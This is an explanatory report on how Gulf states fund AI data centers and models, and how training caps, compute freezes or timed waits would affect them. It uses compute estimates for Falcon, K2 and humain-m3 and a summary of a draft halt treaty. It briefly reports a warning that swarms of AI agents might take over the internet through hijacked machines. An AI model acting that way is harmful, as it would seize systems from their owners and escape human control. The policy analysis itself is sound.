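# Gulf state investment in AI and what a global halt on training would do to it

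## Why Gulf states invest in AI, and what a training halt means

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are among the largest state investors in artificial intelligence (AI). They invest through state-backed companies and sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned funds that in the Gulf hold mostly oil and gas income. The money goes into domestic data centers, the specialized chips that fill them, and shares in the companies that build leading AI models. Qatar and Kuwait do the same on a smaller scale. All four states are seeking income that does not depend on oil.

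Much of this spending is based on the expectation that AI models will keep getting more capable and will need ever more computing capacity. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly called for slower progress. A global halt on training more capable models would affect the Gulf's plans, but how much would depend on what the halt banned.

### An income beyond oil

Oil exporters depend on one product and cannot control how long demand for it will last. Saudi Arabia alone still pumps about 9% of the world's crude, but Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, argues that the revenue and influence tied to oil have already begun to shrink. On this view, Gulf governments are investing oil money in AI as a hedge, since AI might still bring in revenue when oil brings in less. The policy predates the current AI boom. Saudi Arabia published Vision 2030, its plan to diversify its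 economy, in 2016, and the UAE created a ministry of artificial intelligence a year later. Gulf leaders also want AI for military and administrative uses, and they expect that providing computing power other countries rely on will give them some of the bargaining power they have had from oil.

The Gulf states mostly offer what the AI industry is short of. AI infrastructure spending runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, and Gulf funds have cash they can commit for years. Electricity may be even scarcer than money. Data centers are measured by the power they can draw, in gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 megawatts), and Soliman estimates that the world is trying to add 200 to 300 GW of AI capacity over five years. European grids have little spare power. The Gulf has gas, oil, growing solar and nuclear output, open land, and a position between Europe, Asia and Africa that shortens the distance data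 must travel. Permits also tend to come quickly, since the government that owns the fund often owns the utility and much of the land.

The Gulf states can power a very large AI industry with a small part of their energy, and can hope to earn far more from that part than they would by exporting it. A 1 GW data center running all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity. By a rough calculation, gas plants with 50% efficiency would burn the energy equivalent of about 28,000 barrels of oil a day to supply it. Saudi, Emirati and Qatari plans total 8 to 10 GW, by Soliman's count. Even 10 GW would need the equivalent of less than 300,000 barrels a day, while Saudi Arabia alone normally pumps around nine million.

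There are reasons to doubt that the hedge will work. Cooling data centers is hard in a hot, dry region, and those in Saudi Arabia used 15 billion liters of water in one year. Soliman expects energy, rather than chips, to be what limits AI. That may be right for the world, but it is less convincing for the Gulf, where power is plentiful and buying the best chips requires US approval. The hedge also depends on oil more than it appears to, because oil revenue pays for the data centers and gas will power many of them. And it works only if AI does roughly what its builders promise. Soliman, who favors a close US-Gulf partnership in AI, calls that likely but not guaranteed.

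### Who controls the money

In the UAE, the money and the decisions come from Abu Dhabi, the emirate that holds most of the country's oil. Its main AI company is G42, founded in 2018 and chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund owned by the Abu Dhabi government, holds a stake in G42. In 2024 Mubadala and G42 launched MGX, an AI investment fund that Soliman describes as a $100 billion firm. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX.

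Saudi Arabia's equivalent of Mubadala is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the kingdom's day-to-day ruler. In May 2025 he set up Humain, a state-owned AI company backed by PIF. Humain builds data centers and has developed an Arabic language model.

The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's state fund, owns shares in foreign AI companies and backs Qai, a national AI company. Qatar launched Qai and a $20 billion joint venture with the asset manager Brookfield in late 2025. The Kuwait Investment Authority, which manages the Kuwaiti state's savings, has moved more cautiously. In June 2025 it took its main step so far, joining MGX, Microsoft and the asset manager BlackRock in a partnership that finances AI infrastructure. The other two Gulf monarchies have invested only millions, with Bahrain concentrating on cloud services and Oman on chip design and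 assembly.

Control is therefore very concentrated, especially in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. In several cases, the people who would decide a government's position on a training halt also chair the funds that stand to lose from one.

### Training and inference

Training is the computation that creates or improves an AI model, and inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer its users. When someone asks a chatbot for a week of dinner recipes, the answer takes a few seconds of inference on a model whose training ended weeks or months earlier.

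A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, chips repeatedly feed the model text, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that error. During inference, the parameters stay fixed, and the chips use them to turn a question into an answer, one word fragment (or "token") at a time. Both jobs consist almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chips can often do both.

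A data center that can train frontier models, the most capable in the world at the time, can usually serve users as well, but one designed to serve users may be of little use for training. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of the most advanced chips, linked so tightly that they work as one machine. Inference can run on smaller groups of chips in separate buildings, and some chips are suited only to inference.

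The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for every token of training text, and inference takes 2 FLOP per parameter for every token of the answer. Take an invented model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

- Training: 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
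- One answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10¹² × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

The training run takes as much compute as 60 billion answers. A service that gives a billion answers a day uses that much in two months. Inference for a popular model can therefore easily take more compute than training, which is the main reason a halt on training need not leave a data center idle.

### Three forms of halt

A training halt is an agreed stop to training more capable models. Governments could write one in several ways, but most proposals take one of three forms.

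A **training cap** forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP but doesn't restrict inference or data center construction. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would prohibit the hypothetical run described above, but not using the model to answer questions.

A **compute freeze** combines such a cap with a stop or strict quota on new AI chips and data centers. The argument for adding these limits is that a cap alone lets every country keep accumulating chips, so anyone who decides to break the agreement can do so faster each year. For a Gulf state with a half-built campus, a freeze is more serious than a cap alone because it restricts construction as well as computation.

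A **timed wait** is a delay of weeks or months before a stronger model may be trained or used, with no permanent limit on either.

### The slowdown calls of 2026

No global training halt is in force in any of these forms. Investors still have to consider one because a data center takes many years to earn back its cost, and new rules could arrive well after it opens. The people asking for slower progress in 2026 also included AI industry leaders.

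The first large public step came on July 28, when workers at frontier AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller firms. A day later the number had passed 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI supported them as a company. Its statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that AI might at some point speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it.

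One of the signatories was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By September 12 he wanted the slowdown itself. Arab News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown over 'superintelligent' fears* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic a few days before and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In his essay, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

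Support from rivals came within hours. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed that the pace should slow. Others saw a commercial motive, including the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz also quotes and who read the essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. President Trump dismissed the dangers as a "hoax" in a phone call that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took live on stage, and Huang played down the risks too (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*, 2026). Trump's more substantial objection was that a slowdown would hand America's lead to China, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged global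 cooperation unlikely before some major incident. These two opponents probably matter more to the Gulf than all the supporters, because Nvidia makes the chips that Gulf states most want and Trump's administration decides how many they may buy.

Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September. The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

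On November 30 Amodei followed with an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, sets out its five parts, which would bind only companies at or near the frontier:

- risk assessments each time a frontier model enters training or internal use;
- compulsory testing by government or licensed outsiders, with power to block both releases and training;
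- outside evaluators inside the companies;
- a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build the next one;
- capability thresholds that block the training or deployment of models whose safety has not kept up.

The waiting period is a timed wait in the sense defined above. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic bound itself to only 14. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap to commercial pressure. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, to January. The thresholds are closer to a training cap, but they would depend on a model's abilities and safeguards rather than on FLOP. The plan also allows regulators to block a model's release or deployment, which could prevent inference on a new model that failed its tests. None of the five points would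 stop inference on models already released or the construction of data centers.

Amodei also does not want a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

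Accounts of the plan's reception differ. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) stresses that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pleaded for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Both accounts can be true, because the support came from other AI companies and much of the opposition came from Washington. The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established firms shape to suit themselves (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026).

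The demand closest to a compute freeze came a week later from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat. On December 7, Popli (2026) reported in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* that she wanted an immediate pause on both advanced model development and data center construction. This is one senator's position, and a US pause on construction would not by itself stop work on a site in Abu Dhabi. Stopping that work would take an international agreement or an American decision to stop sending the chips.

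## Which AI work in the Gulf a halt would forbid

A halt could cover five kinds of AI work in the Gulf. Foreign companies may train frontier models in the data centers they rent there. Gulf institutions train their own models and fine-tune existing ones, which means training a finished model a little further for a language or a task. Gulf data centers also run models for users, and more data centers are under construction.

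How much of the training a cap would stop depends on where governments set it, so the table covers a low cap and a high cap separately.

| Activity | Low cap (10²⁴ FLOP) | High cap (10²⁶ FLOP) | Compute freeze | Timed wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training by foreign tenants | Stops | Stops above the cap | Stops above its cap | Pauses or slows |
| Gulf-made models | Largest ones stop | Continue | Depends on its cap | Continue |
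| Fine-tuning | Mostly continues | Continues | Depends on its cap | Continues |
| Inference on existing models | Continues | Continues | Continues on existing chips | Continues |
| New data centers | Continue | Continue | Stop, or slow to a quota | Continue |

### How much compute Gulf-made models take

As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so you can estimate the total compute of a run from its published parameter and token counts. Two of the six operations compute the model's prediction, and the other four compute how each parameter should change to improve the next prediction.

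In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research center, released Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) called this the largest openly documented training run to date and ranked the model among the three best in the world.

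The Gulf's largest training runs have hardly grown since. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which is state-funded and based in Abu Dhabi, makes the K2 models. According to *K2-V2* (2025), the December 2025 version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 12.25 trillion tokens in its main stage, which comes to 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It appears to be the largest Gulf-made model whose parameter and token counts are both public.

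Its successor is a family of six models that the university introduced in September 2026. The flagship has 375 billion parameters but took less than half as much compute to train as K2-V2. It is a "mixture of experts", so each token passes through only a small part of the network, and the rule of thumb counts only the parameters in use. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports 23.6 billion parameters in use per token and about 17 trillion training tokens. A smaller model in the family uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token and was trained on more text, so it took nearly twice as much compute as the flagship.

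| Model | Parameters in use per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 12.25 trillion | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32.2 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 6.9 billion | 23.8 trillion | 9.9 × 10²³ |
| K2-Horizon 36B | 4.7 billion | 23.8 trillion | 6.7 × 10²³ |
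| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5.6 trillion | 3.0 × 10²² |

These estimates leave out the last stages of training, which add about a few percent, and other errors could easily be larger than that. The estimates are still accurate enough to compare with thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

Jais, the Arabic-English model that G42 and the same university released in 2023, was far smaller. Its first version had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 395 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²² FLOP.

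Saudi Arabia's newest large model is humain-m3, an Arabic model with 428 billion parameters that Humain announced in September 2026. Liu (2026), in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, reports that Humain built it by training MiniMax-M3, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax, on more than a trillion further tokens of Arabic text. If humain-m3 uses about as many parameters per token as the K2-Horizon flagship, a mixture of experts of similar size, this extra training took at least 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Most of the compute behind humain-m3 went into training MiniMax-M3.

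Humain's earlier Arabic model is ALLaM. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) describes it as the start of a range that now includes a chatbot, Humain Chat, which launched on a version of ALLaM with 34 billion parameters. Training a model of that size from scratch would pass 10²⁴ FLOP after about 4.9 trillion tokens.

A model can also be called "Gulf-made" without being trained in the Gulf. The Falcon team rented up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. The Chinese company MiniMax delivered humain-m3 on commission, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026), so Chinese compliance with a halt might matter more to the next such model than Saudi compliance. A halt could therefore end some Gulf model programs without shutting down any chips in the region.

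### A draft treaty with a low cap

The most detailed proposal for a low cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It sets limits at three sizes:

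- **10²⁴ FLOP:** no new training run may exceed this.
- **10²³ FLOP:** no further training of an existing model may exceed this.
- **10²² FLOP:** any run above this needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be at the site.

Under these terms, Abu Dhabi could not have trained Falcon-180B, K2-V2 or the two largest K2-Horizon models. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon, which the university designed for consumer hardware, is almost exactly at the threshold. *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026) reports that one of the six models can run on a watch. Even the smallest of the six would have needed the two inspectors' signatures.

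humain-m3 would probably fail too. The draft counts all training on a model that predates the treaty as further training, so the limit is 10²³ FLOP, and a trillion tokens exceeds that for any model using more than about 17 billion parameters per token.

So a low cap would take away useful models. *K2-Horizon* compares the flagship with four other open models from about the same time and ranks it first or second on most tests of coding and software tool use. The flagship is weaker on expert-level science.

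Developers could try to fit under the cap by using compute more efficiently. K2-Horizon, another mixture of experts, has 36 billion parameters and was trained on the same data as the 32-billion-parameter model with about a seventh of the compute. It scores within a few points of that model on every benchmark the university reports, and would fall well under a 10²⁴ cap. But the draft also restricts research that would sharply reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, and forbids members to fund, teach or publish anything the treaty's technical body classes as prohibited. This clause might be a bigger problem than the cap for a university that publishes its training data, code and methods. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would still be allowed.

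Scher and colleagues set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the compute used to train the leading open models of mid-2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴. They wanted a margin because better methods have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP now. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the cap immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would have to agree. A Gulf developer planning a two-year program therefore could not count on the cap staying at 10²⁴ FLOP.

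The paper describes its numbers as best guesses and says that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. It is useful here because it shows in legal detail what a strict halt would look like, including the parts on data centers.

### Fine-tuning, inference and construction under the draft

The halt would still allow most fine-tuning. In October 2026 the makers of Falcon published a model for the Emirati dialect of Arabic. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) presents the model as a way to capture local culture as well as speech. Such work needs little compute. A developer could train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion further tokens before reaching even the 10²² FLOP line. At the other extreme, a late fine-tuning stage of the K2-Horizon flagship used 330 billion tokens and about 4.7 × 10²² FLOP. The draft would allow a stage of that size with the inspectors' approval.

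Inference would also continue, but every commercial AI data center in the Gulf would come under inspection. Any group of chips with more capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit is low. The university trained K2-Horizon on servers that each hold eight H200s, a later Nvidia chip with more memory, and two of those servers would exceed the limit.

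The limit of 16 is tied to the training caps. Running at full capacity in a realistic setup, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore do little beyond small runs.

Inspectors must be able to tell inference from training. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, which are good enough for inference but not for training. This would physically alter a Gulf owner's expensive building and lower its value as a training site, even if the treaty later lapsed. Under a harsher provision, the owner must power off a group of chips if the technical body decides that it cannot verify what they are doing. Permission to run inference therefore depends on the monitoring technology, and Scher and colleagues admit that research on that technology is at an early stage.

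The draft does not forbid new data centers. Members could keep buying chips from one another, with approval as the default, while sales to countries outside the treaty would normally be refused. That gives the Gulf states a strong reason to join. But the draft also lets the United States and China limit world production of AI chips each year to a level that replaces old chips and permits "modest expansion". If they used that power, the cap would become a compute freeze, and a campus planned for several gigawatts could end up with finished buildings but too few chips to fill them.

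### Higher thresholds

Other thresholds lie well above anything a Gulf developer is known to have trained. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer, but does not forbid the model. All six K2-Horizon models together come to about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below that threshold. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which Scher and colleagues cite among the proposals to prevent superintelligence, proposes a hard cap at 10²⁷ FLOP. Training K2-V2 took about one two-hundredth of that.

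A rough calculation shows who would feel such a cap. An H200 draws 700 watts. Doubling that to allow for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, a 1 GW site could run about 700,000 of them. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. If a training run achieved 40% of that speed, the whole site would deliver 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and it would reach:

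- 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour;
- the full compute of K2-V2 in about five hours;
- 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days;
- 10²⁷ FLOP in about six weeks.

Newer chips do more per watt and would shorten all of these times. Any developer would have trouble running a whole gigawatt site as one machine, but the comparison holds even if training takes several times longer than these figures. The Gulf's own models cannot be the reason for building at this scale, because they would need only a small part of one campus.

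The level of the cap determines whose work stops. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop training runs for the largest Gulf-made models, along with everyone else's. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would let Gulf developers train with nearly 20 times the compute of their largest run so far, and a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP nearly 200 times. At either of these levels, only the foreign companies renting large blocks of capacity would have to change their plans. A high cap is therefore little threat to a Gulf government that cares most about having its own Arabic models, but a government that cares most about rent from foreign labs still has reason to worry. How much it should worry depends on what those labs would do with the capacity.

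### Training sites or inference sites?

Public plans for the large Gulf sites mention both training and inference but do not specify how much power each would get. In *From Crude to Compute*, the analyst Soliman (2025) proposes a regional system that would train frontier models and run large-scale inference for the Middle East, Africa and South Asia, but no operator has to follow the proposal.

His argument fits inference better than training. He wants American firms to sell computing as a service to countries that cannot build enough of their own, and the Gulf is close to many of them. A training run gains almost nothing from being near users and can be done anywhere with power and a fast internal network. The Gulf's plentiful energy suits both inference and training.

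The main project in Abu Dhabi is Stargate UAE, a planned 5 GW campus in which G42 and OpenAI are partners. OpenAI trains frontier models and also serves more than a billion weekly users, so its involvement does not show whether a halt on training would forbid the work done there. It could use the site for either purpose, or switch between them as its needs change.

The evidence from Saudi Arabia is a little more specific, and it suggests both training and inference. In July 2026 Humain and the Canadian AI company Cohere agreed on a large block of dedicated computing to "power the next generation of frontier AI models", according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure* (2026). That sounds like training, though company announcements can use "frontier" loosely and Cohere's runs might stay under a high cap. The two companies also plan models for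 businesses and governments, which would need inference once they are finished. Humain's other partners include Qualcomm, whose data center chips are designed for inference, and Nvidia and AMD, whose chips can handle both training and inference. Humain Chat and the company's other products need inference capacity every day.

Inference will probably take a large share of the capacity in both countries, and some of the rest will probably go to training by foreign tenants. Nobody outside the companies can reliably estimate either share. A training cap would affect the two countries quite differently if, for example, Abu Dhabi's tenants used most of their chips for training and Riyadh's used most of theirs to serve customers.

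### How American law could reach the Gulf without a treaty

The United States could stop much of the foreign training on its own, without an agreement with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, because it can regulate what American companies do abroad. American law already forbids American companies to bribe officials in other countries, and the sanctions on Cuba have long covered the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. Congress could write a training cap in the same way, so that no American company, and no subsidiary it controls, could exceed the limit anywhere. OpenAI would then have to obey the cap in Abu Dhabi, and so would Elon Musk's xAI, another Humain partner, in Saudi Arabia.

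A halt's effect on the Gulf would depend heavily on how the law was worded. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. If Congress capped training in American data centers and did not mention foreign ones, companies would have a reason to move their largest runs abroad. The Gulf would be an obvious place to go, so the law could raise demand for data centers there.

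Even a well-written American ban on training would not bind Cohere, which is Canadian, or the university in Abu Dhabi. Washington would have to use its control over chip exports to reach them. Saudi Arabia also has a second supplier of models, China's MiniMax. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the humain-m3 deal as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while it pursues American partnerships. If American labs had to stop and Chinese ones did not, the next Saudi model might rely on China even more.

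### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would change

Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict much less. No Gulf developer is yet close enough to the frontier for it to apply. A foreign tenant would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but it could keep training with help from its older models and keep serving customers. A tenant in Abu Dhabi might train more slowly for a while, but it would still have plenty of use for its chips.

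A stricter wait could forbid the next training run from starting. On the rough figures above, a 1 GW site could do about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training in 90 days, and the tenant would lose that training time unless it could bring other runs forward. Most of the chips could switch to inference if there were enough users to serve. The wait would recur with each much stronger model, so a company that produced two a year would spend about half the year waiting, and it might rent less training capacity when its contract came up for renewal.

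## Data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia: who builds, who rents and who carries the risk

A foreign lab that wants less data center capacity in the Gulf can stop paying for the excess only if its contract allows it. The main contracts are secret, but public information shows who is building, how far they have got and whose money is at stake. Abu Dhabi has one very large project with a well-known tenant. Saudi Arabia's Humain has targets at least as large, but it is still looking for much of the funding and many of the customers it needs.

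### The Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE and the United States announced the campus in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5 GW site with a first phase of 1 GW, built by G42 and American partners. A week later, OpenAI presented that first phase as Stargate UAE. At full size, the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

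Six companies are involved in Stargate UAE. G42 pays for the buildings, and its subsidiary Khazna builds them. OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate the data center, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). OpenAI is also the main user. Nvidia makes the chips and Cisco makes network equipment. The role of SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, is less clear. It is a partner of OpenAI and Oracle in Stargate, the American data center venture the Emirati project is named after.

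The first 200 MW is built but not yet running. In December 2025 more than 5,000 people were working on the site, and Mubadala's head, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, promised the 200 MW for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By September 2026 Khazna was promising the fourth quarter instead. In early December it announced that both buildings were finished and commissioning was starting, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Commissioning means testing the power, cooling and other systems before customers depend on them, so full service may not begin until 2027.

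A few months' delay is normal for this kind of project. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100 MW data center in Ajman, a smaller emirate. The Ajman project is more than a year late, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and company statements.

The other 800 MW of Stargate UAE is much less certain. IEEE ComSoc reported in May 2025 that the partners had settled nothing beyond the first 200 MW. Khazna now says it is mobilizing for the next phase. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* gives January 2028 as its central estimate for the full gigawatt, assuming Khazna builds eight more 100 MW buildings largely in parallel. Its latest satellite image, from November 2025, shows only the first two buildings. G42's own estimate was three years, according to UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*,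 a promotional page from before the first phase was delayed.

The remaining 4 GW of the campus is still mostly a plan. When the two governments announced it, nobody had said which companies would build there. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and three chip companies, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Microsoft is the most natural candidate, since it is G42's biggest customer and has invested $1.5 billion in the company.

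OpenAI's public case for the site is about inference. *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes it as able to supply computing to users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished one-gigawatt site could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. Being close to users mainly helps inference, so OpenAI would probably still have a use for the chips under a training cap, even if it also planned to train there.

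OpenAI also seems to have become less keen on projects abroad. It has scaled back plans for other Stargate sites outside the United States, and the Abu Dhabi campus has dropped the Stargate name for its first phase, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an Arabic version of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was making good progress in the UAE. The new name doesn't necessarily change the lease, but since OpenAI is already cutting back elsewhere, it might welcome a legal reason to cut back in Abu Dhabi too.

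### What the $30 billion pays for

Reports usually price the project at $30 billion, but they disagree about how much of it that covers. In January 2026 the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said the campus would cost more than $30 billion to build. Cabral (2026) applied the figure to the full 5 GW in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*. In September Reuters applied it to the 1 GW of Stargate UAE, which would make the cost per gigawatt five times as high. Neither report specifies whether the price includes chips.

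The minister's $30 billion almost certainly covers only the single gigawatt. Cabral adds that the estimate in spring 2025 was around $20 billion. OpenAI had given the Biden administration the same number as the cost of a 1 GW data center, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it will build massive data centers in the UAE* (2025). The $30 billion looks like an update of that estimate.

It probably includes the chips too. Two Saudi figures allow a rough check:

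- **Chips and servers:** Humain's plan for 500 MW of equipment from the chip company AMD came to about $10 billion, or $20 billion per gigawatt.
- **Buildings, power and cooling:** Humain wants to raise $2.5 billion toward 250 MW of data centers, or $10 billion per gigawatt.

Together they make $30 billion. The match is partly luck, because Nvidia's prices differ from AMD's and the $2.5 billion may not cover the whole cost of the Saudi buildings. But $30 billion would be very high for 1 GW of buildings alone and very low for 5 GW with chips. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at $37.9 billion for the gigawatt and $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW. On these figures, the full 5 GW campus would cost $150 billion to $190 billion with its chips.

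Abu Dhabi has so far spent only a small part of this. At $10 billion per gigawatt, the two finished buildings cost about $2 billion. Filling them with chips would bring the total to between $6 billion and $8 billion. If a halt came in early 2027, most of the $30 billion would still be unspent, though G42 may have placed orders that it cannot cancel.

### Humain's targets, customers and money

In September 2026 Humain said its plan for more than 6 GW of data center capacity was on schedule, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. In November its stated aim was 3 GW by 2030, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). The two targets are compatible if the rest of the capacity comes after 2030.

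It is unclear how much capacity Humain has running today. It must have some, since it offers a chatbot and other products to the public. But its recent deals are small next to its targets. The chip loan it signed in November covers about 25 MW, less than 1% of its 3 GW target.

Many of Humain's partners are suppliers. Arab News lists Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Cisco, Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business), Microsoft, Adobe and xAI as partners. Of these, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Cisco are involved mainly to sell Humain equipment. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) described the first round of announcements, which covered up to 500 MW of AMD equipment and 500 MW of Nvidia systems over five years, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The agreement with Qualcomm was non-binding. If Humain buys all this equipment and customers do not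 come, it will already have paid the suppliers.

Amazon is one of the few partners whose plans have a published size and date. In May 2025 it signed a $5 billion agreement with Humain for an "AI Zone" that would run Amazon's cloud services. In late summer 2026 Amazon said it would provide up to 50 MW in the kingdom's first such zone by 2028, which would fill less than 1% of 6 GW. Cohere, the Canadian company that agreed on dedicated computing with Humain in July, is simply a customer. xAI could become a large one because it trains frontier models, though a partnership can be anything from a lease to a statement of intent.

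Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, is another Humain customer and also a part owner. It took 49% of Humain in November 2026, while PIF kept 51%. Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 and contributing computing and other digital assets. It plans to use Humain's services in its own industrial operations. A training halt would hardly affect that work, which needs mostly inference and perhaps some fine-tuning. But the deal also gives the kingdom's main oil company almost half of Humain, the kingdom's main hedge against oil.

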